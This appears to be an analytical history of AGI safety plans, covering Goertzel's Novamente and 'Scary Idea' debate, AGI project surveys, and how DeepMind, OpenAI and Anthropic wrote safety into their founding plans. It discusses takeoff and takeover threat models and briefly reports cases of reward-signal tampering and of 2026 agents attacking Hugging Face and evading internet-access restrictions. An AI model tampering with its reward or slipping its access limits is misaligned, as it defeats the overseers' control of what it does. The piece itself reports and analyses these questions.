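Novamente was to get its values partly from its design and partly from teaching. Goertzel's team wired a component called the PleasureNode so that its activity rose when the system created new patterns, knew a diverse range of them, or preserved old ones that had proved useful. The system would look for ways to increase this activity over the long run, inventing subgoals to do so. Concern for life and happiness would have to be taught, because a young machine has no concept of either. Its teachers would raise the PleasureNode's activity directly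 whenever the system was near living things or happy people, until it came to value life and happiness.

By Goertzel's own reasoning, this plan gives the least protection to the values that concern people. Those values came from training, and he gave them only "a prayer of survival". He expected the wired-in values to survive, but a machine could satisfy all of them without any people. The pleasure signal is also a weak point, because a machine that can edit its own code might turn the signal up itself or take over the teachers' control of it. This resembles Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might come to value approving messages for their own sake.

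The teaching also had to wait, because a machine cannot learn to value human happiness unless it can recognise a happy human, and Novamente had no suitable cameras or microphones. Goertzel thought this was a smaller problem than others the team faced, and put the work off for at least a couple of years.

In the meantime, his team gave the prototypes the goal of keeping themselves healthy, because an early system has to know immediately that using up all its memory is bad. He had hoped that a machine would look after itself only because it could then do more good, and he thought they might be able to remove the health goal later.

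Goertzel had developed these ideas partly in conversation with Yudkowsky and with Peter Voss, who led his own AGI project, and he noted that neither fully agreed with him. He called his conclusions speculation. He wrote that any definite claim about the right way to create a moral AGI would be out of place until people had moderately intelligent machines to experiment with.

### The "Scary Idea"

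In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on Novamente's code, and Goertzel took the title of director of research at the institute. The institute later dropped OpenCog. Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

In 2010 he described his current work on his blog, and readers influenced by the institute told him they hoped the work would fail. One of them wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". He answered in an October essay, later republished by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology.

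Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity. What he rejected was the much stronger claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a provably safe design would be highly likely to do so. He called this the institute's Scary Idea. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself from four premises:

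1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could quickly drift away from them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

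He agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises.

He found the first premise reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. But engineers don't pick minds at random, so the premise matters only if their methods fail to select the kind of mind they want.

He answered the second by pointing out that human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, which suggested to him that they are robust. This reply is weak because humans held the values through all those changes, so we can't infer from them how far a machine's approximate copy would drift.

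His answer to the third premise is stronger, and most of his case depends on it. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely before a machine had obviously shown the intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected machines to reach that level gradually, so people would have time to see what they were dealing with. He had no firm opinion on the fourth premise because he thought the answer depended on features of the machine that only experiments would reveal.

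Invented numbers can illustrate how much this disagreement matters. If someone thinks a hard takeoff is 90% likely, and that it would then have a 90% chance of ending in disaster, the overall chance of disaster is 81%. If someone puts both at 40%, it is 16%. Goertzel could therefore be right that disaster was not "highly likely" and still be taking a risk that hardly anyone would accept from another technology.

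He was willing to take some risk because he thought waiting was dangerous too. People were dying every day of diseases that an AGI might cure, and he joked that if his critics thought he was committing mass murder, then they were killing his grandma. He also suspected that unaided humans could not cope with the other technologies they were developing.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof would need an exact definition of "safe", but people understand their values mostly through experience and empathy. It would also depend on current physics, which scientists may revise. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. He suspected that any intelligent system with realistic resources would be somewhat unpredictable. These are good reasons not to insist on certainty, but they don't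 justify building an AGI without strong evidence, short of proof, that it is safe.

### Learning from early systems

Goertzel proposed experiments instead of a proof. People would build artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot maids, study how they behaved, and gradually work out a theory of machine ethics. Humanity would then decide together whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over the world and keep dangerous technologies from getting out of control.

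This is how engineers usually learn, and it avoids a difficulty of the institute's approach, theorising about machines that nobody could examine. It works if the early systems are similar enough to the later ones to teach useful lessons, and if people can act on those lessons in time. An artificial toddler might behave kindly only because its teachers can switch it off, and a superintelligence that they could not switch off would no longer have that reason.

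The plan also has a political weakness. Goertzel listed a pause as one of the options, but he wrote in the same essay that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress. If he was right, people might have kept building AGI even after experiments revealed a serious danger.

He presented the Scary Idea as a minority view even among futurists, and named Bostrom, Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as people who knew the institute's arguments but did not accept the idea. Bostrom is a doubtful example, given how much care he had called for in 2003.

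### The replies

Readers of the website LessWrong discussed the essay under its own title, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). One reader thought the idea merely extended what was already happening with companies that pursue money without creating anything of value, and political parties that pursue campaign funds at the expense of real issues. The reader asked how people would control something more intelligent than themselves if they cannot control these organizations. Another replied that people were nevertheless better off than a century earlier.

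Much of the discussion concerned Goertzel's suggestion that intelligence might bring empathy. One participant argued that intelligence beyond a certain level must bring empathy, because a mind without it would miss the gains from cooperating with others over a very long future. Another asked how much empathy people have for the bacterium *E. coli*.

A better version of the argument came from economics. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can do 100 units of research or 100 of farming, while a person can do 1 of research or 2 of farming. If the person farms and swaps 2 units of food for 1.5 of research, both gain. The person gets 1.5 units of research instead of 1. The machine gives up 1.5 units of research for the food, whereas growing it would have meant doing 2 fewer units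 of research.

But as several readers pointed out, the principle assumes that neither party can turn the other into something more useful. In this example the machine gains half a unit an hour by trading, but it would gain 100 if it could use the person's land, energy and atoms to build a second machine. It might also lose more by dealing with slow humans than it gained from the trade.

These replies seriously weaken the hope that intelligence will make machines kind. But they barely affect Goertzel's main argument, which rested on a gradual approach to superintelligence. He was not relying on that hope, and had said he was no more certain of it than of its opposite. He also had a point about the missing argument. When one reader made the comparison with companies and parties, another asked for an essay on it, ideally one the institute could use as its own literature.

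### Nine ways to improve the odds

Two years later Goertzel set out a more constructive programme with Joel Pitt, a colleague at Novamente. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, conceded that nobody could guarantee safety and looked for ways to make a good outcome more likely:

1. Build the machine so that it can learn ethics in several ways, including from experience, empathy, habit and reasoning.
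2. Teach it in stages, as one would a child, with sharing before abstract justice.
3. Give it stable top-level goals and let it derive the rest.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.
5. Connect it to the internet and to a wide variety of people, so that it has many teachers.
6. Help people with opposing views work out values they can all accept.
7. Create a community of AGIs that can correct a member that goes wrong.
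8. Develop the software and the theory of its ethics together.
9. Start soon.

The sixth proposal was their alternative to coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky wanted a program to work out what people would want on reflection, whereas Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to work it out themselves. They envisioned long discussions in which opponents explore possible futures together, a method that had helped South Africans negotiate a peaceful end to apartheid. The result would keep the essentials of each side's view instead of averaging the two.

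They admitted that the seventh proposal would fail if one member of the community went through a hard takeoff and left the others behind.

Goertzel and Pitt argued for open-source development first because they distrusted any elite group that claims to know what is best for everyone. They also argued that outsiders can find faults in public code, and that secrecy doesn't prevent a member of the group from defecting or someone else from seizing control. They answered the objection that terrorists could copy the code by arguing that terrorists make little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks and on websites, apparently because they seldom have the skill to turn it into working technology. But an AGI might supply that skill itself, so the comparison is not very reassuring.

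The ninth proposal, to start work on AGI early, sounds odd in a paper about safety. The argument was that computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same ideas lead to faster progress the later people begin. Starting early would give ethical theory time to keep up, before less scrupulous people could rush ahead with better hardware. But early work on AGI also gives those people ideas to use, and it helps only if the work on ethics keeps pace.

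OpenCog's own work suggests that progress on safety was slow. Ten years after Goertzel's essay on Novamente, Goertzel and Pitt reported that their game characters had motives such as maintaining energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt had not chosen the social motives specifically to promote friendliness, and for the moment they mainly wanted to see how the motives interacted. In fairness, progress towards AGI had also been slow, and they wrote that there was no danger of it getting ahead of the theory.

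They didn't expect governments to enforce a slower pace. Before a dramatic breakthrough, officials wouldn't be able to tell AGI research from useful ordinary software, and after one, no country would want to fall behind.

### Hutter, Schmidhuber and de Garis

Hutter's main contribution was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, and gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. It favors simple explanations, because a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI uses the weighted programs to predict the results of its possible actions, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody could run it, because it would need unlimited computing power.

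AIXI's reward comes from outside, and the mathematics is the same whether that reward tracks human happiness or the number of paperclips. AIXI thus fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Hutter may still have cared what the reward tracked. By 2018, AGI safety was an emerging field, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter) said that AGI raises serious safety concerns and collected the research on them.

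Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change will help it achieve its goal. Requiring a proof offers some protection against accidental damage to the goal, but none against a goal that was bad from the start. Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, counted Schmidhuber among those who had in effect declared themselves Singularitarians, people who expect superintelligence and want to help bring it about.

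De Garis worked on artificial brains and published *The Artilect War* in 2005. According to Goertzel and Pitt, he argued that a vastly superhuman mind would be extremely unlikely to care about benefiting humans, and compared this to how people exploit less intelligent creatures. His book describes a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. De Garis expected the conflict to be terrible, but he sympathized mainly with the Cosmists.

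### What the surveys of AGI projects found

The people above were unusually willing to write about the future, so they may not represent AGI builders in general. The best evidence on the rest comes from a decade later, in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum 2017), from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. Baum tried to identify every active AGI project by searching the web, the field's journal and conference proceedings, and earlier technical surveys. He found 45 projects in 30 countries, most of which were not active on safety. Academic projects tended to say their goal was to advance knowledge, while corporate projects more often said they wanted to benefit humanity and were more likely to work on safety.

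Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the exercise with a wider search. They found 72 ongoing projects in 37 countries, including those of Goertzel, Voss, Hutter and Schmidhuber. They classified each project as "active" on safety if it had dedicated efforts, "moderate" if it only acknowledged the problem, "dismissive" if it argued that the concerns were mistaken, and "unspecified" if they could not tell. Again, most were not active on safety, and some were openly dismissive.

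These results rely on what projects chose to publish, mainly in English. A builder who worried about safety but wrote nothing about it would look the same as one who had never considered it. The first survey was also incomplete, since the second found 25 more projects that had been active in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that there may be others.

A count of projects also gives a two-person team the same weight as a large laboratory. The largest projects in 2020 had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest, and included DeepMind and OpenAI, which both worked on safety. The typical AGI project did little about safety, but it was also unlikely to be the one that succeeded.

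### Five kinds of plan

The plans differ mainly in when someone would deal with safety. The table separates reasons about how the technology works from reasons about what is worth having or risking.

| Plan | Example | Reason about the technology | Reason about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | Singularity Institute after about 2003 | A takeoff may leave no chance to correct mistakes | Survival is worth a delay |
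| Safety by upbringing | Novamente, 2002 | A machine must learn complex values from experience | Machines should value life and happiness in general, not only human life |
| Safety learned along the way | Goertzel, 2010 | Progress will be gradual, and theory needs experiments | Delay costs lives too |
| Safety left out | AIXI as a theory; many academic projects | One can study intelligence without settling its goals | Knowledge is worth pursuing for itself |
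| Succession accepted | Moravec; de Garis with misgivings | Moravec expected machines to take over anyway; de Garis thought friendliness almost impossible | Greater minds are worth creating even if they replace people |

Goertzel appears in two rows because his emphasis changed, and the nine proposals of 2012 combine both approaches. The reasons in the fourth row are partly inferred, since people rarely explain why they left something out.

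Goertzel and the institute disagreed mostly about the technology. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a list of shared beliefs, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course. If Goertzel had come to expect a sudden takeoff, his concern for human survival would have given him a strong reason to stop building. De Garis was already more pessimistic about superhuman machines than the institute was, but this did not make him oppose creating them.

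## How did DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic write safety into their founding plans?

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all said early on that AGI might be a catastrophe, but they set out to build it because they thought somebody would build it anyway and it should be somebody careful. DeepMind's founders hoped to be far enough ahead to take their time, and later relied on an ethics board at Google. OpenAI's founders trusted in openness and control by a nonprofit, and Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. By late 2026, none of these arrangements worked as the founders had first described, though OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work that year.

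### DeepMind

Shane Legg first heard of AGI from Yudkowsky in 2000, but he probably did not learn to fear it then, because Yudkowsky was still trying to hasten superintelligence. Legg later studied under Marcus Hutter, and his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), used Hutter's AIXI to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The thesis ended by warning that a superintelligent machine could come close to absolute power. It said people should prepare for this, but did not propose a way to control such a machine.

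In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, and the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. The next year he answered questions about AI risk on LessWrong. He called AI his number one risk for the century and ranked an engineered disease a close second. He said the chance that badly designed AI would cause human extinction soon after reaching human level was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. He also worried that companies or governments might start an arms race once the danger became widely known.

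According to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find money by introducing it to the investor Peter Thiel. Wei Dai looked online for Yudkowsky's reasons for doing so but could not find them. Dai argues that MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race.

The plan's main defender in that discussion replied that Dai was confusing trying to build a Friendly AI with telling people how much superintelligence mattered. He doubted that Hassabis founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, since Hassabis probably expected MIRI to fail and pursued a very different line of research. But he agreed that the publicity may well have brought superintelligence closer. The introduction to Thiel supports this more limited claim, because DeepMind could benefit from MIRI's contacts without regarding MIRI as a rival.

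Hassabis has said in later interviews that he expected the leading project to slow down as it approached AGI and bring in outside scientists to examine the system. This would work only if no other project were close behind. MIRI's plan for a limited AGI depended on the same condition.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board. Google never published its members' names, and according to later accounts, the board met only once. The founders then spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but the talks failed in 2021. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023.

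Richard Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) recalls that when he was at DeepMind, Hassabis held almost all the executive power and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Legg had recently founded two teams, one to work on the safety of AGI and the other to try to build it by training AIs to control virtual bodies in simulated worlds. Ngo's friends called the second one the "danger team". Both teams had trouble recruiting because few people at DeepMind took AGI seriously.

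Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy department in 2018 wrote in a reply to Ngo's post that the company's public relations staff did not take the danger seriously either. The staff wanted researchers who were asked about existential risk to call it alarmism from science fiction, say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and turn the conversation to medicine or the climate. Changing this advice took months of internal argument. The resistance came from middle managers rather than the top, so the founders' views had not reached the people who decided what the company could say.

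Google DeepMind has had a written policy on dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Safety Framework, since May 2024. It allows the company to consider how much danger a release would add. If rivals have already released equally capable models with few safeguards, one more such model may add little. This is sensible for any single release, but it means that careless rivals lower the standard, which the founders had hoped a careful leader would raise.

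### OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of the founders' emails. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a kind of Manhattan Project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but he did not say how to meet it.

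The emails are much more specific about who should have power over AGI. In 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman reminded Musk that they had started OpenAI to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Musk feared that Hassabis would become the dictator, but they pointed out that the terms Musk wanted would let him become one too. Musk left OpenAI in February 2018.

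OpenAI's founders first relied on openness to prevent a dictatorship. If everyone had powerful AI, no single company or person could use it to dominate the rest. The blogger Scott Alexander objected soon after the launch that openness would also give the technology to careless people. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each group that builds an AGI has a 5% chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one of ten independent groups does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Openness therefore makes sense only if monopoly is a greater danger than misaligned AI.

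In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI launched, Sutskever wrote to his colleagues that they should share less of their science as they got closer to AGI. He said "open" meant that everyone would benefit from the results. Musk agreed. OpenAI later stopped publishing the details of its strongest models.

In April 2018 OpenAI adopted a Charter, in which it tried to deal with the danger of a race to build AGI. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

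This is an unusual promise for a company to make, but it applies only if OpenAI itself judges that a rival shares its values and is likely to succeed soon. By then OpenAI would probably be close to AGI too, and would have a strong incentive to find fault with the rival. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause.

The nonprofit's control over OpenAI proved weaker than it looked. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, but it had to take him back within days because most of the staff threatened to leave. In 2024 the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. In a 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit gave up general management of the company but kept the right to overrule it on safety and security. Outsiders who had backed OpenAI for safety reasons, including Open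 Philanthropy with a grant in 2017, had no such right.

OpenAI did slow down in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Charter's clause on rivals does not cover these decisions, because they were about OpenAI's own systems.

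### Anthropic

Dario Amodei had led OpenAI's safety team and then its work on large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. In 2021 he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. They argued that the worst safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models to study safety well, and someone focused on safety had to be among those building them. They hoped other companies would copy their precautions, and called this a "race to the top".

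Alignment was Anthropic's stated reason for existing. Its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, acknowledged that researchers once had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because they had no general and highly capable AI to study. Large language models removed that excuse. Ngo finds this absurd because Anthropic was building an assistant in order to have something to make safe, rather than trying to make an existing one safer.

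Amodei says Anthropic had a usable version of its chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back for fear of speeding up the AI race. Ngo calls this laudable. A reader of his post wondered whether it was wise, since Claude might otherwise have become the chatbot everyone uses, and politicians might have listened more to Anthropic. The case for a careful company rests on its influence, and Anthropic may have missed a chance to gain much more of it by waiting.

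In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels based on the safety levels of biological laboratories, each requiring stronger safeguards than the last. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards for it were ready. Unlike the promise in OpenAI's Charter, which depended on a judgement about another developer, this one depended on tests of Anthropic's own models.

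Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, less than two and a half years later. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is consistent with the company's founding argument, because a unilateral pause could let a less careful company get ahead. But it leaves Anthropic in the position DeepMind's founders started from, in which a company can stop only if it has a large lead.

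Like OpenAI, Anthropic still paused some work when something went wrong. In August 2026 it announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Amodei then called for the whole industry to control its pace and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

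### Alignment or control?

The founding plans gave very different weight to making AGI safe and to deciding who should own it.

| Company | On alignment as a technical problem | On who should control AGI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Legg thought it might decide whether humanity survives, but the company had no method for it | Little at first; after 2014, an ethics board to limit Google's power |
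| OpenAI, 2015 | An important requirement, with few details | The main concern: not Google, and later not Musk |
| Anthropic, 2021 | The main concern, with a programme of experiments | Little at first, beyond the belief that safety-minded people should be at the frontier |

Controlling an AGI and deciding who owns it are separate problems. Sharing an AGI fairly doesn't help if nobody can control it, and an AGI that obeys its owner gives that owner enormous power. OpenAI's founders saw the danger of ownership and responded by starting another company. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI and did the same. DeepMind's original idea of one careful leader required everyone else to trust that leader, but distrust of each leader helped create the next competitor.

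Ngo observes that people at Anthropic now give many reasons for their work. Some talk about alignment, and others about beating OpenAI or China. He points out that Amodei, while at OpenAI, helped create the race that Anthropic now says it must win.

### Did alignment become a licence to build?

In the same post, Ngo argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI at all three companies, and that they persuaded themselves and others that this was safety work. They had planned to make progress on alignment faster than on capabilities (what AI systems can do). He thinks the plan failed partly because almost anyone can invent a story in which their own work helps alignment more than it speeds up AI, and partly because people in the field were afraid to criticise the powerful. He includes himself, and recalls voting down a post that urged more criticism of AGI companies,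 apparently because he feared alienating OpenAI.

He uses "pessimization" to mean people's tendency to produce the opposite of what they say they want. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because that depends on too many guesses about what would have happened otherwise. He concludes that people who pessimize, and communities that don't hold them to account, should not have great power.

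His main evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People say which of several answers from a language model they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers use its scores as a reward for training the first. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, hoping it would lead to ways of supervising machines smarter than their supervisors. In one proposal, debate, two AIs would argue and a person would judge between them. Another, iterated amplification, would combine many AIs that imitate people into something more capable but still safe.

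According to Ngo, the engineering soon became disconnected from these theories. OpenAI's researchers used RLHF to make its InstructGPT model follow instructions, and he thinks a far-sighted developer with no interest in safety would have done much the same. Most of the more ambitious methods never materialized.

The same group made the argument for larger models. In 2019, Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values, according to her book *Empire of AI*, which Ngo quotes. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher at OpenAI, told Sebastian Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine* that they had struggled to get models to obey instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

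Mallaby writes that this scaling started a destabilising race, and names Christiano among those who favoured it. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the strategy inside the company. But Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years there, so others could take his presence as an endorsement.

ChatGPT grew out of a project called WebGPT, which let a language model search the internet. John Schulman, who led WebGPT, persuaded several safety-minded researchers to join by arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the human feedback but dropped the browsing, which was unreliable.

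At DeepMind, Hassabis had doubted that a machine could learn much from language without experience of the world. Irving, who joined from OpenAI, argued that language already contains what people have learned from the world. He also warned his new colleagues that they were behind. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and then led work on Sparrow, which added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hassabis had expected this approach to fail because it seemed too easy, but he later said that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

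By 2022, people who said they were motivated by alignment had built a chat assistant at each of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This weakens the excuse that somebody else would have built one anyway, because, as Ngo points out, that other person was most likely another alignment researcher giving the same excuse.

Hao also criticises the assumption that AGI is inevitable. Amodei told her that nobody knew what AGI would look like, so OpenAI should practise on systems that posed some of the same difficulties. She replies that this justifies building ever stronger models only if AGI is coming regardless. She argues that only OpenAI could have started the race, because it had billionaire backers and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo thinks she goes too far, because computing was getting cheaper and someone would eventually have built large language models.

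Ngo's facts about who built what are more convincing than his judgements of motive. He finds it suspicious that researchers called language models safer than reinforcement learning and then applied reinforcement learning to language models. But researchers could consistently believe that a model trained on human writing and adjusted with human feedback is safer than an agent that learns everything from rewards in a simulated world. Ngo also retracted an accusation that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper showing how predictably language models improve with size, after a reader replied that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months.

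### How much did human feedback speed things up?

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, had defended his work more than three years before Ngo's post. He wrote that researchers had to try the simple solution before they could make much progress on harder problems. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they were not interested in what might later go wrong with the method. He also thought building the method gave safety researchers engineering experience they would need for any future solution.

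He also argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, and that as it became more important, others would have developed it anyway.

Habryka thought RLHF was clearly important to profits. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and he believed RLHF was almost the only thing that distinguished it from GPT-3. He estimated that RLHF had added the equivalent of $10 billion of investment in AI.

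Christiano answered that people had not noticed how good language models had become until ChatGPT, which was easy to use, showed them. He thought developers could have achieved much the same by having the model imitate examples of good conversation, and that the public would have caught on by GPT-4's release at the latest. He also expected Schulman's team would have adopted RLHF, or something equally good, without him.

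Habryka and Christiano were closer than they seemed. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka put total investment in AI that year at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably willing to accept that. He estimated that such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. Habryka thought the money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary investment in AI, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. If that multiplier applied to the whole $10 billion, Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks would become three to ten.

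These estimates come from 2023, and they leave out the possibility that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, which Habryka considered less likely but more serious. Ngo, writing three years later, calls ChatGPT's launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI.

In a footnote he added long after publishing his post, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had increased the rate of progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

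Ngo cites some direct evidence on whether imitation would have worked as well. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 model that was more than 100 times larger and that, Ngo says, had learned by imitation. But Beth Barnes, another researcher, suggested that InstructGPT had adapted too closely to the tastes of the kind of people judging it. Ngo at first thought this made little difference, but later conceded that it might shrink the effect considerably.

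He and Habryka also point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023 and, they say, had not had this training. Habryka based the claim about Bing's training on a guess by the blogger Gwern, so it is weak evidence. Human feedback probably made a better product than imitation alone, but nobody has shown that the public would have ignored a chatbot trained without it.

Another reader thought Christiano's defence was self-defeating. If others would soon have developed RLHF, his work did no good, and if they wouldn't have, he had sped up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently can still matter, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This answers the objection, but his point about timing also applies to the harm. If developing a safety method a year earlier is valuable, he can't dismiss its effect on the AI race merely because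 others would have had the same effect later.

### The overhang argument

Christiano had another reason not to worry about speeding up AI progress. He expected that holding it back would create an "overhang" of unused ideas, money and computing power, making progress more abrupt when someone finally used them. He also expected most useful safety research to come when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study, so they would benefit from reaching that stage early and moving through it slowly.

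Suppose researchers could build a nearly dangerous AI when the world has one million suitable chips, or wait until it has four million. If they wait, they reach the danger later, but have four times the computing power to improve AI quickly from there. A reader of Ngo's post stressed that the argument concerns how fast AI improves once it reaches a given level, not when it reaches that level. Early work can therefore bring the danger sooner and still give people more months with nearly dangerous systems.

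Ngo replies that safety-minded people used the argument to defend speeding up every ingredient of progress, each assuming that some other ingredient would be the limit. Some accelerated algorithms and others investment, until only the hardware supply might still hold progress back. Excitement about AI then drew huge sums into hardware. He cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

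In the example, early success might persuade investors to pay for the other three million chips. The reader who defended the overhang argument acknowledged this problem but had not worked out how large it was. Another reader thought the most dangerous period would now probably coincide with the fastest growth in hardware, so the attempt to use up the overhang would have about the worst possible timing.

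Ngo recalls that Altman made the same argument for faster progress in 2022 or 2023. Ngo believed him until he learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create the surplus of hardware that Altman had warned about.

### Are careful companies better than the alternative?

Several people in the discussion of *What just happened?* defended those who build AI. One said that the people who build AI decide how much care goes into it, so persuading everyone who feels afraid to quit is dangerous. If everyone with such fears had stayed away fifteen years ago, in this person's view, Google's other researchers, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would still have made progress, only more slowly. Nobody at the top of the frontier companies would have taken existential risk seriously, and officials would have dismissed warnings from outsiders.

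Someone else objected to a kind of false accounting, in which people credit a company with all the good it does but say that its harm would have happened anyway. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that AGI has a 60% chance of going well if an ordinary company builds it first, and an 80% chance if a careful one does. A careful company joins the race and has a 30% chance of winning. If its entry has no other effect, the overall chance rises from 60% to 66%:

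0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 60% = 66%

But another competitor may make everyone hurry. If hurrying reduces each company's chance of success by ten percentage points, the overall chance falls to 56%, and the careful company has made things worse by joining, even though it would be the best one to win. If hurrying reduces each chance by only three points, the overall chance is 63% and joining was worthwhile. The careful company's good intentions affect only its own 80% chance of success. Its effect on the other companies can matter more, and it has a strong incentive to underestimate that effect.

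Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI, took the criticism more seriously than most. He agreed that he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and wrote that he should change what he does if those choices had made things worse. But he wanted the benefits counted too. Developers could have ended up with AIs that did not reason in readable text, or that could make money but were useless for investigating other AIs, and he thought safety research had helped to avoid some of this.

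Ngo agreed that several things had gone better than he expected, but thought people had mostly been lucky. He compared the situation to the years before the First World War, when each country had sensible-sounding reasons to arm. Marks suggested that some safety researchers were more like engineers who make weapons more accurate, which may spare civilians but also makes their own army more effective. Ngo accepted the comparison and imagined a peace movement whose leading members made weapons so accurate that they attracted vast new investment in arms, after which nobody could tell the movement's sincere members from the others.

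Marks does not think people who want to improve the world should normally help their favourite AI company go faster. He recommends joining independent evaluators, government institutes or safety teams instead. His advice supports safety research inside companies but doesn't justify founding them.

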